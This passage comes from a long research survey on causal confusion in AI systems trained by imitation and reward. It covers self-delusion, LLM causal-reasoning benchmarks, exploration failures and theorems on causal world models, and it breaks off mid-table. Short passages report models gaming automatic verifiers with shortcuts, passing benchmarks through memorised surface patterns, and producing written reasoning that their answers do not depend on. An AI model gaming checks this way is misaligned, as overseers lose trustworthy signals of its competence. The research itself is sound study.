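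The objection seems to work quite well for prediction. Suppose people use sunscreen on 70% of sunny days and 5% of others, whatever they are wearing. On days with both shorts and sunscreen, the chance of ice cream is about 90% in the sunny town and 84% in the cloudy one. The gap between the towns shrinks from 32 points to about 5 because the two clues together make sunshine very likely in both. A long document offers many more clues. The reply still holds for interventions, because the model also has to know that sunshine leads people to use sunscreen and not the reverse.

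Another commenter disputed the claim that scale doesn't help, arguing that larger models should discard false causal links because the true structure allows a shorter description of the data. Ten things that all depend on the weather have 45 links between pairs, but a model that represents the weather needs only 10. However, when a page doesn't mention the weather, a mention of shorts still improves the prediction, so training to predict doesn't push the model to drop that link. A further comment suggested that a model could well learn both the causal account and the correlations. It could then explain the causes correctly but still rely on the correlations when it acted.

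Several people expected a little further training to solve the problem. One cited evidence that networks which rely on a misleading feature have often learned the right features too, so retraining only the last layer can be enough. In reply to a similar comment, Kirk and Krueger said that more training on new recordings might only teach the model the new correlations. They thought training on the results of its own actions would do more, but left open whether it would do enough. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* later drew a hopeful conclusion from the same distinction. If larger pre-trained models were bringing less new ability than people had hoped, perhaps developers were scaling up the wrong thing, and should teach models to predict the results of their own actions.

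### A model that takes its own guess as evidence

A model trained to imitate people can also be misled by its own output. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. Kirk and Krueger regard it as a perfect example of causal confusion that comes from training on recordings.

In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The expert opens each box about half the time and always finds the prize. The model learns that the two boxes are equally likely to be opened and that the opened box will contain the prize.

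Both lessons are correct as forecasts of the expert's behaviour. But when the model acts in the expert's place, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is 50%. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew. The model treats its own choice as the same evidence, even though it chose without knowing where the prize was.

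The mistake gets worse over repeated choices, because the model can become more confident in a choice even when it fails. Suppose one lever pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and an expert who knows which is better chooses it 90% of the time. A model imitating this expert pulls lever 1 at random and gets nothing. If it treats its own pull as an expert's choice, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 1 is better by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The missing payout multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Each failed pull therefore multiplies the odds by 6, making the model more confident in lever 1.

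| Failed pulls of lever 1 | Confidence in lever 1 if the model counts its choices as evidence | Confidence if it counts only the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 2 | 97% | 31% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 23% |

Skinner thought his pigeons' habits fed themselves through lucky coincidences. This one needs no luck at all.

Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this by having the model treat its own actions as interventions (last column). For the boxes, P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) is 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) is still 0.5, because the model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is. The model should learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. It can do this with Thompson sampling, each time drawing a hypothesis and doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true.

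They tested each version on a five-armed slot machine in three runs of 20 rounds. The version that counted its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. The repaired version tried several arms in every run and chose the best one in at least eight of the last 10 rounds.

The repair requires knowledge of the causal structure, as we would expect from the hierarchy theorem. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the model opened, the model would be right to expect it there, but the recordings of the expert would look the same.

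Language models face a version of the same problem. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. A model may write the same sentence as a guess, but because such sentences in its training text came from people who knew, it may treat the guess as fact in the text that follows. The problem disappears if the menu is in the prompt, because the model then has the same information as the writer it imitates.

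Ortega and colleagues also show how to train a network to make the distinction. The network chooses its own actions, and training corrects it towards what the expert would have done at that point, much as DAgger does for driving programs. Kirk and Krueger point out that this requires access to the expert during training, and that Ortega and colleagues offer no way to do it from recordings alone.

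### Learning from recordings how to experiment

A model can nevertheless learn from recordings how to find out about causes. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents later met causal links that were not in the recordings, they ran experiments themselves and acted on what they found. Language models could do something similar when the prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

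This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, because the agents learned the new facts from interventions they made after training. The recordings supplied a procedure. The agents also had less reason for self-delusion than the model with the boxes, because the recordings included the results of the expert's experiments, which could explain what the expert did next.

In 2025, other researchers tested whether a model can learn about causes from reports of interventions without intervening itself. They trained a small GPT-style network on text in an invented language that described interventions on simple artificial systems and conclusions about what would have happened otherwise. The network could then answer what-if questions about systems for which it had seen only noisy reports of interventions. This supports the commenter's claim that text contains more than correlations, at least when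 the text is accurate and the systems are simple. Ordinary text also contains many false claims about causes.

### What models say about causes

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a test that psychologists use to study superstition in people. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed between 20 and 100 patients, saying whether each had received a treatment and whether each had recovered. The treatment never made a difference. For example, the recovery rate might be 40% both for patients who took a pill and for those who did not. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was always 0.

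GPT-4o-Mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, while Gemini answered 0 most often, about a fifth of the time. Familiarity with real medicines doesn't explain the high ratings, because the models rated invented treatments at least as highly as real ones.

The test can't distinguish a belief that the pill works from a tendency to avoid the end of the scale, a problem that Carro and colleagues acknowledge. It included no effective treatments, so a model that answered 50 whenever it was uncertain would look superstitious even if it would have rated an effective treatment 95. The models also date from 2024 and answered without reasoning step by step.

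In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) did include data in which the effect was real. They gave models figures on a drink and health, changing only whether the drink was called "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and whether the figures showed benefit or harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave answers that matched the drink's name in all four combinations, whatever the figures showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the figures.

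In the main part of the same study, ten models analysed datasets with built-in traps, such as a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The best model, o4-mini, earned 61% of the available marks when told what the trap was and 18% when asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. When it could write and run code, the second score rose to 33%. Some of the drop from 61% to 18% may come from the marking, since the easier questions also specified what to report. Even so, these models often appear to have been able to adjust for a confounder but not to have looked for one unprompted.

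More recent comparisons with people give a better impression of language models. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models 11 problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. In each problem, two independent causes could produce the same effect, as when either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn.

Suppose rain and the sprinkler each occur independently on half of all days, each always wets the lawn, and nothing else does. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain is only 50%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. The drop in this example is 50 percentage points, but the students in the experiment lowered their estimates by only about 10. Most of the models adjusted more than the students did. Most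 also avoided the common human mistake of thinking one cause more likely merely because the other is present.

The experiment didn't specify how strong or common the causes were, so there was no single right answer, and a larger adjustment isn't necessarily better. Dettki and colleagues found that the models treated the stated causes as almost the only ones, while people allowed for unmentioned causes. The models' approach is usually correct in a puzzle, but it would work badly in the ice-cream towns, where the record omitted the cause that mattered. Irrelevant sentences also disrupted many models' judgements, although reasoning step by step helped.

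### Shortcuts in the tests themselves

A high score on a test of causal reasoning may reflect something that only correlates with causal reasoning. CLADDER, a widely used program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions that state a causal diagram and some probabilities. Current reasoning models regularly score over 90% on these questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, investigated how much causal reasoning such scores require.

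Many of CLADDER's questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two numbers in the text. A random forest, a simple statistical method with no understanding of language, scored 87% using superficial features of the questions. Four language models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

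Clarke and colleagues then changed the questions given to five leading models. Removing the background conditions and the causal diagram lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. Removing numbers needed for the calculation lowered it more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 had answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

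On CounterBench, an independent test with similar wording, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about chance. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models had learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the models had ignored the diagram, because a careful reader who saw two probabilities and no diagram might reasonably assume the simplest diagram and get the right answer. The random forest also scored 79% on CounterBench, so that test contains surface patterns too, and the language models weren't using the same ones as the random forest. Still, the results undermine the use of CLADDER scores as proof of causal reasoning, because a model could score well by using surface patterns in the questions.

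*METER* (2026) removed questions that models could answer without reading the accompanying passage, which guards against part of this problem. It tested all three of Pearl's levels on the same passages. Irrelevant details misled the models when the task was to identify causes, and on the higher levels the models' answers often departed from what the passage said.

### From answers to actions

All these tests measure a model's stated judgements, but a belief in the sense used here shows in what a policy does when conditions change, and the two can differ. The models that searched the web whenever a meaningless label appeared might well have said, if asked, that the label was irrelevant. A model that misjudges how effective a pill is might still behave sensibly if it could run a trial.

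In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in simulated systems whose causes they knew. In one part, models answered yes-or-no causal questions and could collect data before replying. In the other, the model had 15 experiments to find out why a production system was failing and recommend a repair.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the questions correctly in one set-up but almost never both repaired a system and explained the fault. GPT-6 Astra answered only 62% correctly in the same set-up, perhaps partly because it had just four turns for each question. Yet it succeeded on 43% of repairs, more than any other model. So a model's score on the questions was a poor guide to how well it would investigate. Models that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, which suggests that most failures came earlier, when the models were choosing what to try.

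## The locked chest: how often reward training must see the right action succeed

The models that investigated a broken production system failed mostly because of what they chose to try. Reward training is also limited by what a model tries, because it makes an action more likely only after the model has taken that action and succeeded. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model has to take the right action and succeed before training changes a belief it already holds.

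### A key that usually works

Their models play a text game in which they have to leave a room. One to three obstacles block the exit, and two tools lie next to each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, while the hammer does nothing. A few chests have changed, and only the hammer opens them. A failed attempt always produces the message "nothing", so a single failure with the key could mean bad luck or a changed chest.

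If v is the share of chests that have changed, the ideal belief that this chest is one of them, after k failures of the key, is

v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

Suppose v is 0.05, so that 50 chests out of 1,000 have changed. The key always fails on those 50, and on the first try it also fails on 190 of the other 950. After one failure, the chance that the chest has changed is 50/240, or 21%. A second failure leaves 50 changed chests and 38 normal ones, which raises the chance to 57%, and a third raises it to 87%.

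If there is time for only one more attempt, the key is the better choice after one failure, because it works with probability 0.79 × 0.8 = 63% and the hammer with probability 21%. After two failures, the key's chance is 35% and the hammer's is 57%. The hammer becomes the better choice once its chance of working passes 44%.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a script. The script knew v and, after each failure, switched tools with a probability equal to the ideal belief. The models learned to hedge almost exactly as the script did. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves.

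| Share of chests that have changed | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Chance of choosing the hammer before RL | After RL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Training moved the models towards the better choice in both directions, even though the key wins most games and rewarding those wins might have made the models more stubborn. They stopped hedging in line with the evidence, because the reward depends on good choices, not accurate odds. Training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in average reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

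### When the hammer is rare

In those games the script had often switched to the hammer at the right moment, after two failures with the key. To make this rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games played by a second script, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late for a switch to matter. Depending on the mix, as many as 1 in 23 or as few as 1 in 23,000 of the decisions made after two failures were switches to the hammer.

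Models learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs when the share was 1 in 23, but in none of 90 runs when it was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, training cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The game had nine rules like the one about the chest, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine, 53 learned to switch for all of them, and only 19 fell in between. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn to switch for all nine and the other for none.

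### Counting the groups that succeed

The model was trained with a form of GRPO, so it could learn to use the hammer from a group of attempts only if, in at least one of them, it switched to the hammer in time and won.

The researchers can use the original model to predict, before training starts, which runs will learn to switch. They calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. If a single attempt at a problem has probability q of doing so, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number. A run has a one in ten chance of learning to switch when this number is about 10, an even chance when it is about 35, and a nine in ten chance when it is about 80.

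A standard run has 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of four. If 5% of chests have changed, 1,280 groups get a changed chest. Switching after two failures takes six moves (take the key, use it twice, take the hammer, use it, leave), and only half of the games allow six or more. That leaves 640 groups that could succeed. Suppose q is 4% in those games. Each group then has a 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15% chance of at least one success, so about 96 groups should succeed over the run.

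With groups of 256, the same number of attempts makes only 400 groups. Of these, 20 face a changed chest, and 10 of those have enough moves. Nearly all 10 will include a success, but 10 groups are too few. A second success in the same group adds little, so most of the extra attempts are wasted.

The table extends the example to games that showed the switch ten times less often, assuming q falls to 0.4%. Both values of q are invented. The odds come from the curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted to 400 runs, and the last column gives their actual results for these settings.

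| Switch in the original games | Group size | Budget | Expected successful groups | Odds of learning to switch | Runs that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23 | 4 | Standard | 96 | 95% | 9 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | 256 | Standard | 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| 1 in 232 | 4 | Standard | 10 | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| 1 in 232 | 4 | Four times | 41 | 57% | 15 of 20, with the row below |
| 1 in 232 | 4 | Eight times | 81 | 91% | |

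So a switch that looked impossible to learn needed only four to eight times as much training. For a switch ten times rarer than that, the researchers estimate that half the runs would need about 40 times the standard amount.

Each repeat of a problem also counts as a new group. All 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch when they went through the same 400 problems eight times. Using the training budget for one long run worked better than starting over, which threw away progress towards the first successes. With one long run, 9 of 10 models learned to switch, but with eight short runs from the original model, only 3 of 10 did so in any of them.

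The number 35 is specific to this game and this training recipe. Across 12 variations of the recipe, the number of successful groups still predicted the results better than the number of attempts or the number of different problems, but training with a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many successful groups.

### A habit that carried over

The models didn't have to discover each exception separately. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails, and applied it to a rule where switching had never been rewarded. If larger models learn the same way, their training would not have to expose false beliefs one by one.

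The habit of switching after a failure may help less elsewhere. It transfers easily here because all nine rules have the same structure and the alternative always lies next to the obstacle. It also begins with a visible failure. The villager never sees the bell fail, and the maze agent never saw its shortcut fail once it had settled on its routes, so the habit would not have helped either of them.

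The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and their language had 108 words. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when its prior preference for the usual tool was weak, and 74% when the preference was strong. Switching too rarely would therefore probably not be its problem in this game. But it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not train it with rewards to test how often it must see the right action succeed.

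### Do language models run their own tests?

A model that investigated unprompted would produce more of the successes that training needs. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language agents do this, using the blicket detector, a machine psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. Some objects, called blickets, can turn on the machine's light. Under an "OR" rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an "AND" rule, all the blickets must be on the machine.

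The text version gave the model four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model had up to 32 steps to put objects on the machine or take them off, one at a time. It then had to identify the blickets.

Suppose a model puts object 0 on the machine and nothing happens, then adds object 1 and the light comes on. Object 1 may be enough, or the machine may need both. Taking object 0 off would show which. If the model never does this, it can keep believing that object 1 works alone, because the light will come on every time it adds object 1.

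All the models did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally worse under the AND rule. A program that always chose the most informative test solved both versions perfectly, so the AND rule isn't harder to discover in principle. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, at times ruled out possible explanations more slowly than an agent acting at random.

Poor testing explained only some of the models' mistakes. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the results of the program's tests, their answers improved, but most models still made mistakes. They tended to prefer an OR rule even when the evidence supported an AND rule. Adults had shown the same bias in earlier experiments, while four-year-olds had correctly concluded that the machine needed both objects. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but didn't test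 this.

Their remedy was to have the model first write many different possible rules as short computer programs. The model treated these rules as equally likely and chose actions to eliminate as many as possible. With enough rules, it did as well under AND as under OR.

Some newer models need less help. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a similar test with four objects. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 AND trials and all 24 OR trials, but DeepSeek's ordinary chat model succeeded in only 1 of 24 AND trials and 11 of 24 OR trials. Among adults, 34 of 51 succeeded with AND and 48 of 51 with OR.

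In the same study, people did better when they saw the results of their own tests. Under the AND rule, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% of them were right. A language model in pre-training is like the group that watched, since it reads about experiments that other people chose.

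Agents that learn only from their own rewards have not done better. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on the blicket test, describes earlier agents, trained by reinforcement learning or behavioural cloning, that learned the causal arrangements they saw in training but could not handle new ones.

Models also tend to choose tests that fit their current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other sets of three to test. A model that sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers" might try 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "increasing numbers", that set fits both the rule and the guess, so the model doesn't learn that its guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown this, because it fits the rule but not the guess. All 11 models proposed more tests that fitted their guess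 than tests that contradicted it.

Among models that reasoned before answering, instructions to look for opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to do this without the instructions, and the improvement carried over to the blicket test, another case of a general habit of testing transferring to a new problem.

### Options that models never try

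The river ordeal showed that a rational learner may stop testing an option after some bad results. Language models often never try some options at all. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 turns with a set of buttons that paid different amounts. The larger models tried only 65% of the buttons when there were 10 and 45% when there were 20. They mostly stopped trying new ones after about 10 turns and kept pressing the best they had found. They had enough turns to press every button at least once, though Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that 50 turns is rather short for 20 buttons.

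Part of the models' difficulty was acting on what they had worked out. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate which button a standard exploration formula would recommend. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. Okcu, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a newer model that had to fetch a key and reach a door (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026). In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way, then walked into it.

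The smallest Gemma model had a different problem. If its history showed one action repeated many times, it nearly always chose that action again, however small the reward. Schmied and colleagues compare this to the copycat behaviour of robots trained by imitation, and suggest that the model's repetition comes from training on text.

Rewards helped with both problems. Reinforcement learning increased the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points, and adding a bonus for each new button raised that share from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every button at the start helped most. The largest model then chose almost as well as the exploration formula, which shows that it could use test results well enough when it was made to run the tests.

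These were small models from 2024, and GPT-5's results with the blicket detector suggest that stronger models explore better. But *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that language models still did worse than simple programs that explore first and then stick with the best option, on every task and budget tested. One model searching for the highest point of a landscape often settled near a minor peak and spent most of its remaining tries there.

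### Can outcome rewards tell a shortcut from a cause?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chang (2026) argues that outcome rewards can't correct false beliefs about causes and in fact strengthen them. In Chang's example, packages on red shelves fall 70% of the time because those shelves stand near a busy loading dock. Only 10% of packages would fall from a red shelf far from the dock. As long as the red shelves stay where they are, a model that attributes the falls to colour makes the same forecasts as one that attributes them to the dock. Both receive the same rewards, so each correct forecast strengthens the false belief along with the true one.

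A policy that follows a shortcut earns the same reward as one that follows the cause only if both give the same answer in every rollout. A shortcut that gives the right answer in 95% of rollouts earns an average reward of 0.95, while a policy that follows the cause can earn 1. Moving the coin in a few levels was enough to change the behaviour of the CoinRun agents, although their reward still depended only on reaching it. The locked-chest models also learned when to abandon the key, although they were rewarded only for getting out.

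Chang accepts that acting on the world can separate causes from correlates, and proves that an action works as an intervention if the agent's control signal alone sets the variable. Chang says that moving an object or writing to a database meets this condition. But the maze agent chose all its moves and still learned a shortcut, because its choices depended on what it had seen.

Chang's experiments put 1,360 written scenarios to already trained models and asked whether a causal claim was valid. They involved no further training, so they don't test whether rewards strengthen false beliefs. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-5.2 accepted 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 0.9%. Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" corrected about a quarter of its errors, while naming the flaw in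 the claim corrected 78%. The 78% is less impressive than it looks, because naming the flaw nearly gives away the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues provide better evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, cut its written reasoning short at different points and checked whether its answer changed. Training generally made the answers more accurate, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answers came to depend less on the reasoning. On many of these tasks, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written reasoning may never have been necessary. When several ways of reaching an answer work equally well, an outcome reward has little influence on which one the model uses. A little training on good examples beforehand, or an extra reward for answers that depended on the reasoning,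 fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that contradicts the strong form of Chang's claim. A model learned a shortcut under one automatic check of its answers, but an identical model didn't learn it under a check that first renamed the objects in the problem. Both checks looked only at the final output. Renaming the objects intervened on a feature that should not have mattered, which made the shortcut fail but left a correct rule intact.

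An outcome reward can therefore remove a shortcut if training includes rollouts where the shortcut fails and the model sometimes succeeds another way. In the locked-chest runs that never learned to switch, the shortcut failed often enough, since one chest in 20 needed the hammer, but the model almost never succeeded in those rollouts.

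## How many interventions the training of advanced AI would supply

A shortcut can survive training if it fails in too few rollouts. How many such failures a learner needs to see depends partly on who chooses the interventions that cause them, and a scientist who can choose freely needs surprisingly few.

### Ten experiments for a thousand variables

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to reveal every causal link among N variables. In each experiment, the scientist sets some of the variables at random, as the coin toss set the barometer's needle, and observes the rest. A scientist who can randomise only one variable per experiment needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case, which is 999 for 1,000 variables. A scientist who can randomise any number of them at once needs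 only log₂N, rounded down, plus 1, which is 10 for 1,000 variables.

Testing many pairs of variables in each experiment reduces the number of experiments needed. Randomising A but not B shows whether A affects B. Randomising neither shows whether the two are linked, but usually not in which direction. Randomising both shows nothing about the link, because randomisation overrides any influence that one has on the other. Each pair therefore needs either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and another with neither variable randomised. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 variables, and a single experiment that randomises 500 of the variables tests 250,000 of those pairs in one direction.

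The scientist can plan the 10 experiments by numbering the variables from 0 to 999 and writing each number with 10 binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Each pair also gets its second test, because no number below 1,000 consists of ten 1s. A million variables would need only 20 experiments. If the scientist can randomise at most 125 of the 1,000 variables at a time, 35 experiments are enough.

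An "experiment" here may involve thousands of trials, because Eberhardt and colleagues assume enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. They also assume no feedback loops, no bias in which cases enter the data, and no hidden common causes.

The barometer shows why hidden common causes matter. With two variables, the formula gives two experiments: watch the dial and the sky, then set the dial by coin toss. The first shows that low readings and storms go together, and the second shows that the dial doesn't affect the storms. Assuming no hidden common cause, storms must lower the dial. Someone who had never heard of air pressure could follow the procedure perfectly and reach this false conclusion, unless the order of events revealed the mistake.

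### What an agent that copes with change must know

Developers don't give a language model a list of variables to randomise, but Richens and Everitt's result applies however an agent is trained. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts, or changes in its environment, must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

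In their setting, the agent sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score for the result. A shift is an intervention that fixes a variable, flips it or moves it by a set amount, regardless of the other variables. Shifts also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. If regret is zero under every such shift, then in almost all environments the agent's choices are enough to work out the causal diagram of everything that affects the utility, along with all the probabilities in it.

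The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose closing the shutters always gives a utility of 0.8, while leaving them open gives 1 in dry weather and 0 in a storm. The agent should close them when the chance of a storm exceeds 20%. The agent can't see the dial. We tell it that someone will push the dial low today with probability q, and that otherwise an imaginary machine will prevent any storm. If x is the chance of a storm after someone pushes the dial low, the overall chance of a storm is qx, and the agent should start closing the shutters when q passes 0.2/x.

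An agent that knows the dial has no effect uses x = 0.31 and switches at q = 0.65. An agent that believes the dial causes storms uses x = 0.80 and switches at q = 0.25. We can therefore work out x by raising q and noting when the decision changes. Repeating this with a high dial shows whether the dial makes any difference. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, recovering the causes of each variable in turn.

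An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret in this example never exceeds 0.01, our estimate of x can be wrong by about 0.016. If the limit is 0.02, the estimate can be wrong by about 0.03. Richens and Everitt prove that the error generally grows in proportion to regret while regret is small, although weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram. In these tests, the regret of the agent with the false belief reaches up to 0.12, when q is just above 0.25. A guarantee that regret stays below 0.12 in these tests would therefore rule out the false belief, but a looser guarantee might not.

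The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the task easier, so an agent that has to notice the shift would need at least as much causal knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that determines the utility. This is more restrictive, because it excludes most reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves things around.

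Much less follows if none of the shifts directly changes a given variable. Suppose an agent does well in a thousand climates that differ only in how often the air pressure falls. A low dial reading means an 80% chance of a storm in all of them, so an agent that falsely believes the dial causes storms still makes the best decision every time and has zero regret. The false belief does no harm because no shift moves the dial without the pressure. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer kinds of shift to have learned some causal knowledge, but not the whole diagram.

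The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt argue that rewards from many environments give agents an incentive to learn causes, but add that agents can't learn a causal model that their training data leave undetermined.

### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. It defines a *world model* as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and shows how to calculate these estimates from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. For example, a robot may choose between a goal it meets if a door opens on at most 30 of 100 tries and a goal it meets if the door opens more often. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and repeating the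 choice with numbers other than 30 narrows down its estimate of how likely the door is to open.

Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in each estimated probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.5 is within 0.075 of the true value. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still be as capable as the theorem requires. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would require goals with about 2,200 steps.

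New goals also require less causal knowledge than new environments do. An agent that knows exactly how likely each combination of dial reading and weather is after each of its actions can plan perfectly without knowing whether the dial and the weather affect each other at any given moment. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. This last assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, which let false beliefs persist in the river ordeal.

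*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the assumption that the agent sees everything and allowed it to act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) did much the same for agents that do well only on average. But Nayebi stresses that an agent can do well on a set of tasks without making distinctions that the tasks never test. Even an agent that knows exactly what each action would do may not know what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently.

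In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that one guarantee can cover every goal. They prove that any imperfect agent of a standard kind will fall arbitrarily far behind the best possible agent on some sufficiently long goal. For instance, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each step is less than 1% as likely to complete 500 steps in a row. They therefore check an agent's knowledge of each transition separately. They point out that an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of the parts of its environment that it doesn't rely on, and that the error may go unnoticed until a long plan depends on those parts.

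*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that competence averaged over a set of tasks implies only a partial world model. Pursuing a single goal requires very little knowledge of the world. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for one goal in a world with n states and m actions contains n log m bits of information about that world. With 1,000 states and four actions, this is 2,000 bits, while a full world model would have to specify four million probabilities.

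### What each stage of training varies

These theorems don't establish which tests occur in real training. The table gives a rough account of five ways models learn, inferred from how each one works because developers don't publish counts of interventions.

| Stage | Who acts | What varies | What stays constant | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The people described in the text | Subjects, writers and circumstances | The record itself | At the next token, as a wrong prediction of the text |
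| Human or model preferences | The model writes and a judge chooses | The answers | The judge, and the world outside the conversation | When the judge compares answers, if the judge notices |
| Outcome rewards | The model | The task and the model's actions | The type of checker and the software set-up | By the end of the rollout |
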